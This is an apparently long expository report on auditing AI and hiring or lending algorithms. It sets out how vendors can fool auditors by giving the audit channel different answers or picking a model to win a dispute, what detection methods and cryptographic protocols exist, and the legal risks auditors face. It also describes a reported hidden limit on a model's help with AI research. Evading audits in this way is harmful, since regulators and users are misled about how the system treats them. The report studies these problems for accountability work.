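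Auditors and users can see different results without any deception by the vendor. An app and an API can give different answers for engineering reasons, and Facebook blamed a technical error when it left half its American users out of a research dataset. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice. A model may also respond differently to a test even if nobody at the vendor planned it, as may have happened with Vohra and Ravikiran's side-by-side job applications.

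To accuse a vendor of deception, an auditor needs evidence that the answers depend on who is asking and that the vendor intended this. Experiments can show that the answers depend on the asker, but evidence of intent usually has to come from internal documents or a witness. Without Meta's documents, the Japanese search results would have looked like good news.

### How few answers a vendor has to change

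Godinot and colleagues calculate how much a vendor would have to falsify to pass a fairness audit. They measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

Suppose an auditor sends a hiring model 200 applications with White names and 200 with Black names, and will fail the model if the gap in recommendation rates exceeds 5 percentage points. Without tampering, the model would recommend 116 of the White-named applicants (58%) and 104 of the Black-named ones (52%), a gap of 6 points. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the vendor needs two changes to pass. It could change two rejections of Black-named applicants to recommendations, which would raise their rate to 53%.

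With groups of different sizes, a change in the smaller group has the larger effect, because each person makes up more of that group's rate. No single change can close the gap by more than 1 divided by the size of the smaller group. Therefore:

changes needed ≥ (gap − threshold) × size of the smaller group

In the example, that is (0.06 − 0.05) × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 applications had Black names, a single change would hide up to 2.5 percentage points, so auditors should keep the groups balanced when they can.

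Changing two of the 400 answers matters mainly because the audit has a pass mark. With 200 unrelated applications in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so the auditor could not reliably tell a gap of 5 points from one of 6 even if the vendor were honest. If the auditor instead reports the estimated gap and its margin of error, two false answers barely change the result. To hide a serious disparity, such as by bringing a gap of 15 points down to 5, the vendor would have to change at least 20 answers, or 5% of the total.

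### Questions with known answers

An auditor can try to catch these changes with check items, which are questions for which it already knows how the vendor's real system responds. For example, it might have asked the public product the same questions earlier from an ordinary account. If the answers in the audit differ, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

Suppose the vendor changes m of the n answers in the audit, and the auditor has included k check items. Let q be the chance that a check item looks like any other question, so that the vendor does not know to leave it alone. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of exposing at least one change as:

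chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

The part inside the brackets is the chance that one check item reveals nothing, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all of them reveal nothing. If q is 0.8, an audit of 400 questions gives these results:

| Answers the vendor changes | Chance of exposure with 5 check items | Chance of exposure with 50 check items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
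| 20 | 18% | 87% |

The auditor would need 74 check items for a 95% chance of exposing 20 changes, and 748 for the same chance of exposing two, which is more items than the whole audit contains.

The formula assumes that the vendor changes answers to check items as often as answers to other questions. An auditor may be able to improve the odds of catching a change, because only some changes help the vendor. In the hiring example, the vendor gains by recommending a Black-named applicant whom the model would reject, or by rejecting a White-named applicant whom the model would recommend. Check items of those two kinds are more likely to reveal a change than items chosen at random.

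Check items work less well on chatbots, which may answer the same question differently even when the vendor treats auditors and users alike. A single mismatch is therefore very weak evidence of different treatment by a chatbot vendor, though it would be enough to reveal it in a credit-scoring program that always gives the same decision for the same data.

### The limits of a single source

Check items depend on information from outside the audit. Without it, an auditor who can use only a channel that the vendor controls cannot detect consistent fairwashing. As Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, the vendor can run a second, fairer model and connect it only to the audit channel. That model's answers would be consistent with each other and would pass the fairness test, as an honest vendor's would. Sending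 more questions would only make the auditor's measurement of this second model more precise.

A vendor could also answer an audit honestly and change the system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness this could add if the new system has to repeat its old answers only for the cases the auditor examined. They count the people whose decisions the vendor could reverse to widen the gap, meaning those it currently rejects in the favoured group and those it currently accepts in the other. If there are N of them and the auditor examines B cases, then in the worst case:

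increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / size of the larger group

Suppose a lender has 5,000 applicants in each of two groups and accepts half of each. It could widen the gap by rejecting the 2,500 it accepts in one group and accepting the 2,500 it rejects in the other, so N is 5,000. Even if the auditor chose its 400 cases as well as possible, the lender could still create a gap of (5,000 − 400)/5,000, or 92 percentage points. To limit the gap to 10 percentage points, the auditor would have to examine 4,500 cases.

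No sensible lender would go that far, since its applicants would notice. The calculation also assumes a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary statistical models and neural networks, the possible manipulation was smaller than the worst case, and it shrank as audits grew larger but did not disappear. Auditors should therefore return later with new cases, because a dishonest vendor would have preserved its answers to the old ones.

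### Comparing the audit channel with what users get

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose adding a second source that the vendor does not control, such as decisions collected from its public website. The auditor then tests separately whether the answers in the audit channel are fair and whether they match what users get.

The two sources may not match even if the vendor is honest. For example, a hiring company's audit API might include a field for gender, while applicants on its public site submit only a CV. The auditor has to guess each applicant's gender from their first name before comparing the two sets of decisions, and some guesses will be wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed gender from the last letters of French names and were right 94.2% of the time, so an honest vendor should produce mismatches in about 5.8% of comparisons.

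An auditor can use a binomial test to decide how many mismatches are too many. The test assumes that, if the vendor is honest, each comparison independently has a 5.8% chance of a mismatch. Out of 127 comparisons, an honest vendor would produce about 7 mismatches on average, and the chance of 13 or more is 3.3%. An auditor who accepts up to a 5% risk of a false accusation would therefore flag the vendor at 13 or more mismatches.

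If the vendor changes a share g of the answers being compared, the mismatch rate becomes:

mismatch rate = g × 94.2% + (1 − g) × 5.8%

When g is 10%, the rate rises to 14.6%, and the auditor has about a 94% chance of counting at least 13 mismatches. When g is 5%, the chance falls to about 54%. In the hiring example, two changes in 400 make g only 0.5%, and the chance of a flag is about 5%, hardly more than for an honest vendor. The test can catch a vendor that hides a large disparity, but it is unlikely to catch one that only needs to get just under the pass mark.

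Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such an audit with American census data, adding French first names to the records. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and women received the favourable prediction at 24% of men's rate. The simulated vendor had to raise this ratio to 80% on its audit channel, which it did by reversing 32% of the unfavourable predictions for women. For example, if 50% of men and 12% of women got the favourable result, the vendor would have to raise the women's rate to 40% by reversing 28 of every 88 unfavourable predictions, or about 32%.

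The researchers report detecting this manipulation 70% of the time, using 127 cross-checks from a budget of 750 queries. The 70% figure is only a rough guide, because their own detection formula gives nearly 100% for the same inputs. One possible reason is that the formula applies the 32% to every comparison, although the vendor changed answers only for women with unfavourable predictions. The paper also includes a formula for how much manipulation it takes to fool an auditor with one source, but it always gives a negative number, so auditors should not use it.

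The detection rate also depended on how the vendor chose which women's results to reverse. It ranged from 80%, when the vendor chose at random, to 37%, when it started with the women who had come closest to a favourable result. A vendor that expected cross-checks would presumably use the second method, so 37% may be the more realistic figure.

The auditor must work out the normal mismatch rate without the vendor's help. If manipulation had pushed the rate to 34%, the auditor would find about 43 mismatches in 127 comparisons, but the vendor would still pass easily if it had persuaded the auditor to expect that rate from bad guesses alone.

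This requirement is hard to meet for chatbots, because nobody outside the vendor knows how much the app and the API would differ if the vendor were honest. Even for social networks, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues go too far in saying that any discrepancy between the API and the website would signal intentional manipulation. New videos reach TikTok's research API after a delay, for example, which would produce mismatches without any deception.

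The tenants' association can avoid much of this problem by comparing accounts in its own name with volunteers' accounts in the same app. It could use several of each and assign questions to the accounts at random. Suppose its own accounts got 3 bad answers out of 200 and the volunteers' accounts got 16 out of 200. The difference would be 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 10.6 points if the answers are independent. Differences between the app and the API could not explain that result. Using several accounts of each kind also makes it less likely that the association would mistake an A/B test for different treatment of auditors.

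### A manipulated model that everyone gets

Comparing two sources does not help if the vendor gives auditors and users the same manipulated model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company could do this to win a dispute with one person.

Suppose a rejected borrower sues a lender, arguing that its model should have approved her. The lender could edit the model's parameters so that it rejects her and treats everyone else in its test data exactly as before. Chou and colleagues tried this on four standard datasets about credit, income and reoffending. For all but one person in the data used to check the models, they could reverse that person's decision while keeping the overall prediction error within 1% of the original model's. An auditor who could only send queries would see a normal, accurate model.

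An auditor with the training data and code could detect the edit, because running the code would produce the unedited model. But the lender could instead train many ordinary models, which often disagree about individuals even when equally accurate, and keep one that rejects the borrower. Running the code would then reproduce the chosen model. Chou and colleagues conclude that an auditor could catch this only if the lender had registered its plan for choosing a model before training it.

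An outsider cannot see the code or the plan. But if the borrower had saved the model's earlier decision about her, she could at least show that it had changed.

### Hiding the real audit inside a larger one

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that stops a vendor from knowing which of its answers the auditor will examine. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a large set of candidate questions.
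2. The vendor answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers. The fingerprint does not reveal the answers, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to them.
3. The auditor secretly chooses a random sample of the questions and retrieves only those answers.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a record without revealing which one. In simplified form, the auditor sends one encrypted number for each stored answer, a 1 for the answer it wants and a 0 for every other. The vendor multiplies each answer by its number and adds up the results. If the answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the encrypted numbers are 0, 0, 1 and 0, the total is 1, which is the third answer. The vendor can do this arithmetic while the numbers and the total stay encrypted, so it can't read them. Each retrieval took about a millisecond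 from a 128-kilobyte database and less than four seconds from an 8-gigabyte one, so computing time should not be a serious obstacle.

Because the vendor does not know which answers the auditor will retrieve, it has to falsify enough of the whole set to make a random sample look fair. One test used a model that predicts reoffending and had a gap of 16.4 points between racial groups. To hide half the gap, the vendor had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, but 156 when the auditor secretly drew the same number of cases from a set of 2,778. With 50 check items, the chance of exposure rose from 68% to 90%.

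Part of that improvement comes from assuming the vendor is cautious. Hiding half the gap across the larger set would take about 78 changes, the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit. But the researchers assumed that the vendor wanted at least an 80% chance of passing and would leave a safety margin in case the random sample looked worse than the whole set. They calculated that even erasing the whole gap could not guarantee that chance, so the simulated vendor erased all of it. A vendor willing to risk more could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

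The protocol also works badly when one group is small. In a test with hate-speech data, the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, and 50 check items had less than a 3% chance of exposing the vendor even when the sample was hidden. The vendor can still falsify its answers to the whole candidate set, since it knows every question in it.

The main obstacle for outsiders is that the vendor has to take part. Godinot and colleagues designed the protocol for a regulator with the power to demand the vendor's cooperation. A vendor has no reason to answer thousands of questions in a special format for a tenants' association.

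### Auditors who work for the other side

A vendor could also influence an audit through one of the people conducting it. Organisations might combine their results because each has too few cases, or cases from only one part of the population. If they cannot share private records, they may exchange only totals, and then nobody can check whether a member invented its figures.

Suppose ten advice centres each ask a chatbot 100 questions in fluent English and 100 in halting English. Nine of them find bad advice in 10% of the fluent cases and 20% of the halting ones. The tenth is secretly working for the vendor and reports bad advice in all of its fluent cases and none of its halting ones. The combined rates are then 19% for fluent English and 18% for halting English, which hides the 10-point gap that the other nine centres found.

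Nobody would believe such crude figures, but more careful lies can also work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 honest auditors testing a language model that labels online comments as toxic. The model flagged 43.6% of comments mentioning Muslims and 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians. When every auditor reported once, two false reporters were enough to bring the estimated gap within the permitted 5 points.

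Taking the median of the auditors' results, a common protection against extreme values, does not solve the problem, because honest auditors may get unusual results if they serve unusual populations. A centre that mostly helps recent migrants, for example, could appear to be reporting false results.

Biswas and colleagues therefore compare each auditor with its own past. The auditors report in rounds, and an honest one that draws its cases at random from the same collection should get similar rates each time. A false reporter who keeps adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's will be less consistent. The method measures how far each new report departs from that auditor's earlier ones, in standard deviations, and caps this number, S, at 8. The report then counts with a weight of:

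weight = 1 / (1 + S)²

A report one standard deviation from the auditor's past rates gets 1/4 of its normal weight, and a report at the cap gets 1/81.

The researchers tested this with 1 to 19 false reporters alongside the 20 honest auditors. On a dataset of short biographies, where a model guessed people's occupations, the share of audits that an unfair model passed fell from 97% to 3%. On the online comments, it fell from 97% to 26%, and all the remaining failures came from a case with a true gap of 6 points, only 1 point over the limit. In that case, the method wrongly passed the model half the time even without false reporters.

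The method may be weaker against a consistent liar than the results suggest. If the vendor told its accomplice the true gap in advance, the accomplice could choose one set of false rates and report them every round. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade such checks, but argue that doing so leaves the attackers unable to respond to the honest reports. The researchers also assume that the vendor answers auditors as it answers everyone else, so the method does not protect against ordinary fairwashing.

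The tenants' association has a simpler option because its test questions can describe invented tenants. It can ask every partner for full transcripts, with links to the conversations, and repeat a random sample of the tests itself.

### Defences for an uninvited auditor

An uninvited auditor cannot make a vendor commit to its answers in advance, hand over its code or take part in a cryptographic protocol. Its one advantage over a regulator is that the vendor may not know the audit is happening. Most of the auditor's defences help to keep the audit hidden or to check whether the vendor has noticed it.

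| Defence | What it can reveal or prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use ordinary accounts with no visible link to the auditor | Prevents special treatment of known auditors | The vendor recognises the pattern of questions |
| Take questions from real conversations and keep them private | Prevents preparation for predictable tests | Too few people donate conversations |
| Use donated answers as check items | Can reveal answers that users would not get | The chatbot's answers vary naturally, or the product has changed since |
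| Compare declared accounts with undeclared ones | Can reveal that the answers depend on who is asking | The vendor links the two sets of accounts |
| Repeat the audit with old and new questions | Can reveal repairs limited to the published examples | The new questions are easier or harder than the old ones |

The last method would also have been useful in Japan, where the regulators could have searched the library for their usual keywords and for new ones that scammers also used. If scams had disappeared from the first set of results but not the second, the regulators would have learned that the clean-up targeted the keywords they usually searched for. They could also have asked volunteers to record the advertisements in their own feeds, which don't depend on keywords.

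The tenants' association should write more questions than it needs and set half aside at random before it starts testing. Suppose the chatbot gives bad advice on 20% of the other half, and the association publishes that half with its findings. Three months later, it tests both halves. If the failure rate is 2% on the published questions and 19% on the unpublished ones, the vendor has probably corrected the published examples without fixing the problem. If both rates have fallen to about 2%, tenants are probably getting better advice too.

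The unpublished questions lose some of their value once the association has sent them, because the vendor may have them in its logs. The association should therefore send only some of them each time, from accounts that the vendor has no reason to link to the association. Vendors' terms of service may forbid this concealment.

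## Terms of service, account bans and lawsuits

Volunteers who sign up for a chatbot accept the vendor's terms of service. If a tenants' association auditing the chatbot runs a program through their accounts or hides why it is asking, the vendor may close the accounts, block the traffic or threaten to sue. Closing an account is quick and cheap, so an auditor is more likely to lose access than to be sued.

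### What the contracts forbid

Vendors usually write one contract for the app and another for the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover its Claude apps and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover the API, while Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to both. OpenAI has its *Terms of Use* (2026) for ChatGPT and a separate *Services Agreement* for businesses and API customers. The rules that matter most to auditors are:

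| What the auditor does | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a program through the chat app | Forbidden, "whether through a bot, script, or otherwise" | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" |
| Runs a program through the API | Allowed, within the usage policy | Allowed, but no extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services" |
| Tries to get past the safeguards | Forbidden "without prior authorization from Anthropic" | Customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" |
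| Tries to work out how the system is built | API customers may not "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | ChatGPT users may not try to discover its "underlying components" |

An auditor may therefore automate queries to the API but not to the app that most tenants use. Wang and colleagues probably broke these rules when they used a program to question chatbots through the apps. Volunteers who type the questions themselves avoid this problem, but each needs their own account because both vendors forbid sharing logins.

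Some clauses could restrict more than auditors expect. OpenAI might argue that fingerprinting a model or extracting its system prompt violates its ban on attempts to discover underlying components. Anthropic forbids using Claude's answers to train any AI model without permission, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. An auditor who trained a small classifier on those answers to sort refusals from advice would break the rule as written. Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid using the apps in ways the company reasonably believes expose it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that might cover testing the app to publish an embarrassing result.

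Google restricts publication more directly for some preview products. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to "disclose Generated Output to a third party", so an auditor could not publish an example of a bad answer. Google exempts some models on its business platform, including Gemini 3 Flash.

An auditor who compares several vendors has to check each one's terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

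### The June 2026 dispute and Anthropic's terms

A technical block can affect people whose work the contract allows. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic placed a hidden limit on Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, Anthropic wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

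Anthropic's terms did not ban AI research. The consumer terms, dated October 2025, forbid developing products that compete with Anthropic's. The commercial terms, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to June 2025, forbid building "a competing product or service", including by training competing models. A university group studying how models learn, or a firm testing them for safety, would not obviously break either set of terms. But the safeguard selected requests by subject, so it could still have affected their work. A critic in the Wired story that Willison linked to gave the example of outside evaluation firms, whose work would have suffered if Anthropic had secretly degraded the model they were testing.

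Those researchers would have struggled to show that Anthropic had broken the contract, because it supplies the service "as is" and its consumer terms let it modify the service without notice. Public criticism led Anthropic to end the secrecy, but Willison argued that it should have dropped the restriction too.

### Suspensions and identity checks

Anthropic may limit or close an account on suspicion of a violation. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give API customers written notice of a suspension, but accepts no liability for lost data. An auditor banned by Anthropic may not use another account to get around the ban. OpenAI lets users appeal to its support team.

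Midjourney banned the account of Reid Southen, a film concept artist, after he reported that its image generator reproduced scenes from well-known films. He opened another account to continue testing, and Midjourney banned that too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-wrote, cites his case as one in which a company suspended a researcher without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The paper adds that a ban can also stop a researcher's unrelated work if that work needs the same model.

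Identity checks can reveal an audit to the company, which could then give the auditor special treatment. Anthropic's API customers must answer reasonable requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". If asked, the tenants' association could answer honestly and reveal the audit, or refuse and risk suspension. Anthropic also runs verification programmes in which cybersecurity and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. These allow some tests that would otherwise be blocked, but only for researchers who identify themselves.

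### Computer crime, contract and copyright in American law

A vendor can challenge an audit under several areas of American law, and an auditor who is safe under one may still lose under another.

| Area of law | Who can bring a case | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Federal prosecutors, or a company that has lost at least $5,000 | The auditor accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access allowed |
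| Contract | The vendor | The auditor accepted the terms and broke them and, to win damages, this caused a loss |
| Copyright | Whoever owns the copied material | The auditor copied protected material without permission or a legal exception |

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish hacking. It forbids obtaining information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Some prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms of service had violated the Act, which would have made many audits federal crimes.

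Christian Sandvig, whose team had proposed the five audit designs, challenged that reading in court with three other academics. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment websites to test for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act, though judges elsewhere do not have to follow his ruling. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

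The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use. The Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. It did not decide whether a contract can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can.

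*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping pages open to everybody is probably not access without authorisation. hiQ eventually lost, though people often cite the case as a victory for scraping. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors' fake accounts. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping.

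*hiQ* is less useful to chatbot auditors than to people who scrape public pages. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that prominent chatbots required an account, unlike search engines, and that their answers were not publicly visible.

A warning letter can also change an auditor's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the Act when it kept collecting data after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given permission. In March 2026 a judge applied that reasoning to Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" of a violation because Perplexity had continued after Amazon's letter.

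The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on 4 August, holding that the facts did not show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court did not decide whether Perplexity had lacked authorisation. An auditor might argue by analogy that when a volunteer runs a browser extension on their own laptop, only the volunteer accesses the platform. But that argument could depend on how much control the extension's maker has, and the ruling came at an early stage of the case.

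Copyright law can sometimes help a scraper. In 2024, a judge in California used it to dismiss X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public posts and sells scraping tools (ArentFox Schiff, *Can You Prevent AI From Scraping Your Website Data?*). X's users own their posts, and the judge would not let X use a contract to gain a copyright owner's power to stop others from copying them. The court's order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* also notes that X was selling its own tools for extracting the same data.

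OpenAI and Anthropic both give users whatever rights the company has in its chatbot's answers, so neither could easily use copyright to stop an auditor from publishing them. But a rule against automation limits how people use the service as well as what they copy, so a court might enforce it despite the argument that defeated X.

Copyright law also forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from vendors' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

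British law is similarly mixed for auditors. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. Copyright law lets people doing non-commercial research copy material for computer analysis if they can lawfully read it, and a contract cannot take that right away. EU law gives universities and similar bodies a comparable right, and also requires the largest platforms to provide data access. Neither copying right obliges a vendor to keep an auditor's account open, and data protection law still applies to any personal information the auditor collects.

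Most disputes between the association in Leeds and Anthropic would also go to an arbitrator in Dublin instead of a British court. Anthropic's API contract with British customers is subject to Irish law.

### Two browser extensions and a lawsuit

In 2020, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory built a browser extension that let thousands of volunteers share the political advertisements Facebook showed them. That October, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop, but they continued. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also ended their access to its advertising library API and CrowdTangle.

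Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, required it to act. Within days, a senior official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research. Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code, said the extension did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Facebook did not sue and the extension kept working, but the researchers lost access to the official data they had used alongside it.

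The German group AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram study under less pressure. From 2020, about 1,500 volunteers used its browser extension to record their Instagram feeds, and the group reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and European data protection law. It mentioned "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening to sue. No court considered the privacy complaint, and nobody can now check the group's findings against the data.

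In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had scraped posts to study hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. At a hearing reported by Courthouse News, X's lawyer argued that CCDH could not exempt itself from the ban on scraping "based on what they believe is a higher cause". Judge Charles Breyer replied that X had not mentioned security when it estimated its damages, and that he thought the case was about suppressing harmful information. He dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that he saw X's similar lawsuit against another watchdog, Media Matters, as further evidence that X wanted to punish its critics.

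X appealed, arguing that its complaint concerned the scraping, not the report, and that CCDH was an activist group that had manipulated the data. Civil liberties groups support CCDH. The ACLU's *Amici Curiae Brief* (2023) argues that California courts should refuse to enforce a contract against public-interest research because enforcement would violate public policy.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical, with one questioning X's claim for damages and another doubting that anybody could be liable for publishing true information. If the court rejects only the damages claim, vendors could still ban scrapers and seek court orders to stop them. A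 victory for X would be much more serious, because a vendor could demand compensation for customers it lost when an auditor published an accurate finding.

### The safe-harbour proposals

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI developers make two voluntary promises to researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed published rules for disclosing faults. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because protection from lawsuits is of little use if they lose access to the system.

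Trusted universities or non-profits could decide who qualified for protected accounts, so developers would not have to rely on researchers' own assurances. Alternatively, developers could run a transparent appeals process for researchers they had suspended. The paper argued that existing access programmes were no substitute because developers chose the participants and could favour researchers who shared their views.

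The idea of a safe harbor for AI researchers came from computer security. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on bias or bad advice. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers, while AI safety researchers still faced an implicit threat of account bans.

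In March 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a way for outsiders to report flaws. Researchers would submit a standard report describing the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. Vendors would accept reports about many kinds of harm, not only security holes, and would protect the people who sent them. A central body would pass each report to every affected company, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

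Adoption has been patchy. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that join promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

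CyberScoop contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep tighter control over outside testing. According to its *Terms & policies* page, OpenAI has a vulnerability disclosure policy that defines good faith. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and to coordinate with the company before publishing. That limit on testing works for a security hole, which one example can prove, but it suits the tenants' association badly because measuring a 2-point gap in the quality of advice may need thousands of queries.

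The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the original proposal. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who study the most serious risks of their models and meet certain conditions. But the promise covers only evaluators the vendor has given access to, so someone who tests the public app uninvited cannot rely on it. It is also unclear whether bad advice about evictions would count as one of those risks.

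### The vendors' case for control

Vendors have good reasons to be suspicious of people who call themselves researchers. A university academic built the quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and its users were told it was for research. A request for help with a nerve agent looks the same whether it comes from a safety tester or someone planning to poison people, so if a vendor exempted everyone who claimed to be testing, anyone could get around its safeguards by making that claim.

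This is a strong argument for checking who gets an exemption from safety rules, but not for banning somebody who asks ordinary questions about eviction notices, as any tenant may. Letting universities approve accounts, as Longpre and colleagues suggest, would also keep the decision away from the company whose reputation is at stake, although small groups without academic contacts might again be excluded.

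Privacy matters more when an audit collects other people's posts than when it records a chatbot's answers to invented questions. A browser extension can capture the names of strangers who commented on a post. A vendor could address this by asking the auditor to delete particular fields or by having an independent engineer inspect the code. Facebook's response to the Ad Observatory went well beyond such steps by also cutting off access to tools that Facebook had approved.

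Model copying is hard to distinguish from a thorough audit, because both involve sending a model huge numbers of varied questions and saving the answers. A vendor can reasonably ask who is behind traffic on the scale of Tonneau and colleagues' 14.8 million prompts. It has less reason to ask about the name-swap example, because 2,340 one-word answers would be almost useless for training a rival model.

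### How much research the threats prevent

Limited evidence suggests that fear of reprisals deters research. Longpre et al. report, based on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, that some researchers wait for others to go first, choose less sensitive subjects or share findings only with close contacts. The people in those discussions know the field well, but they were also campaigning for a safe harbour, and nobody counted how many projects had changed.

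AlgorithmWatch's decision is better evidence, because it followed a specific warning and ended a specific project. Sandvig and his colleagues took the risk of prosecution seriously enough to sue and spend four years in court. Other researchers go ahead despite the risk, as Bekavac and Mayer did, and the Ad Observatory continued for months after Facebook's first letter.

Published audits can't show how often fear of the vendor leads people to abandon an audit, since abandoned projects don't produce papers. A better study would survey everyone who had planned an audit over some period, perhaps found through ethics boards or grant applications, about which projects they dropped and why. It would also have to distinguish fear of the vendor from other reasons, such as lack of money or a dull result.

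Even a vendor that almost never sues can deter a small group from publishing an audit. Suppose the group has £60,000 in the bank and sees a 1 in 50 chance that its report will bring a lawsuit costing £300,000 to defend. The average cost is £6,000, which the group might accept if it could spread the risk over many audits. But it has one audit to publish, and a lawsuit would bankrupt it. A university with its own lawyers could take the same risk more easily, so legal threats probably affect who audits AI systems as well as how many audits there are.

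## Invited testing, withheld models and the dispute over how much access is enough

An auditor invited by the vendor has little reason to fear a lawsuit and may see records that outsiders cannot. But the vendor decides who tests the system, which version they get, how long they have and what they may publish. Each of these decisions can change the findings, even if every answer the auditor receives is genuine.

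### The vendor's choices

HireVue hired ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its interview software. ORCAA interviewed stakeholders and reviewed documents about one use of HireVue's ready-made tests, screening applicants for early-career jobs. In January 2021 HireVue announced that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read ORCAA's report, objected that the report could not support such a broad claim. ORCAA had not examined the products that critics mainly complained about, including software that analysed applicants' faces. HireVue said in the same announcement that it had stopped analysing faces, but the audit still did not cover the other disputed products.

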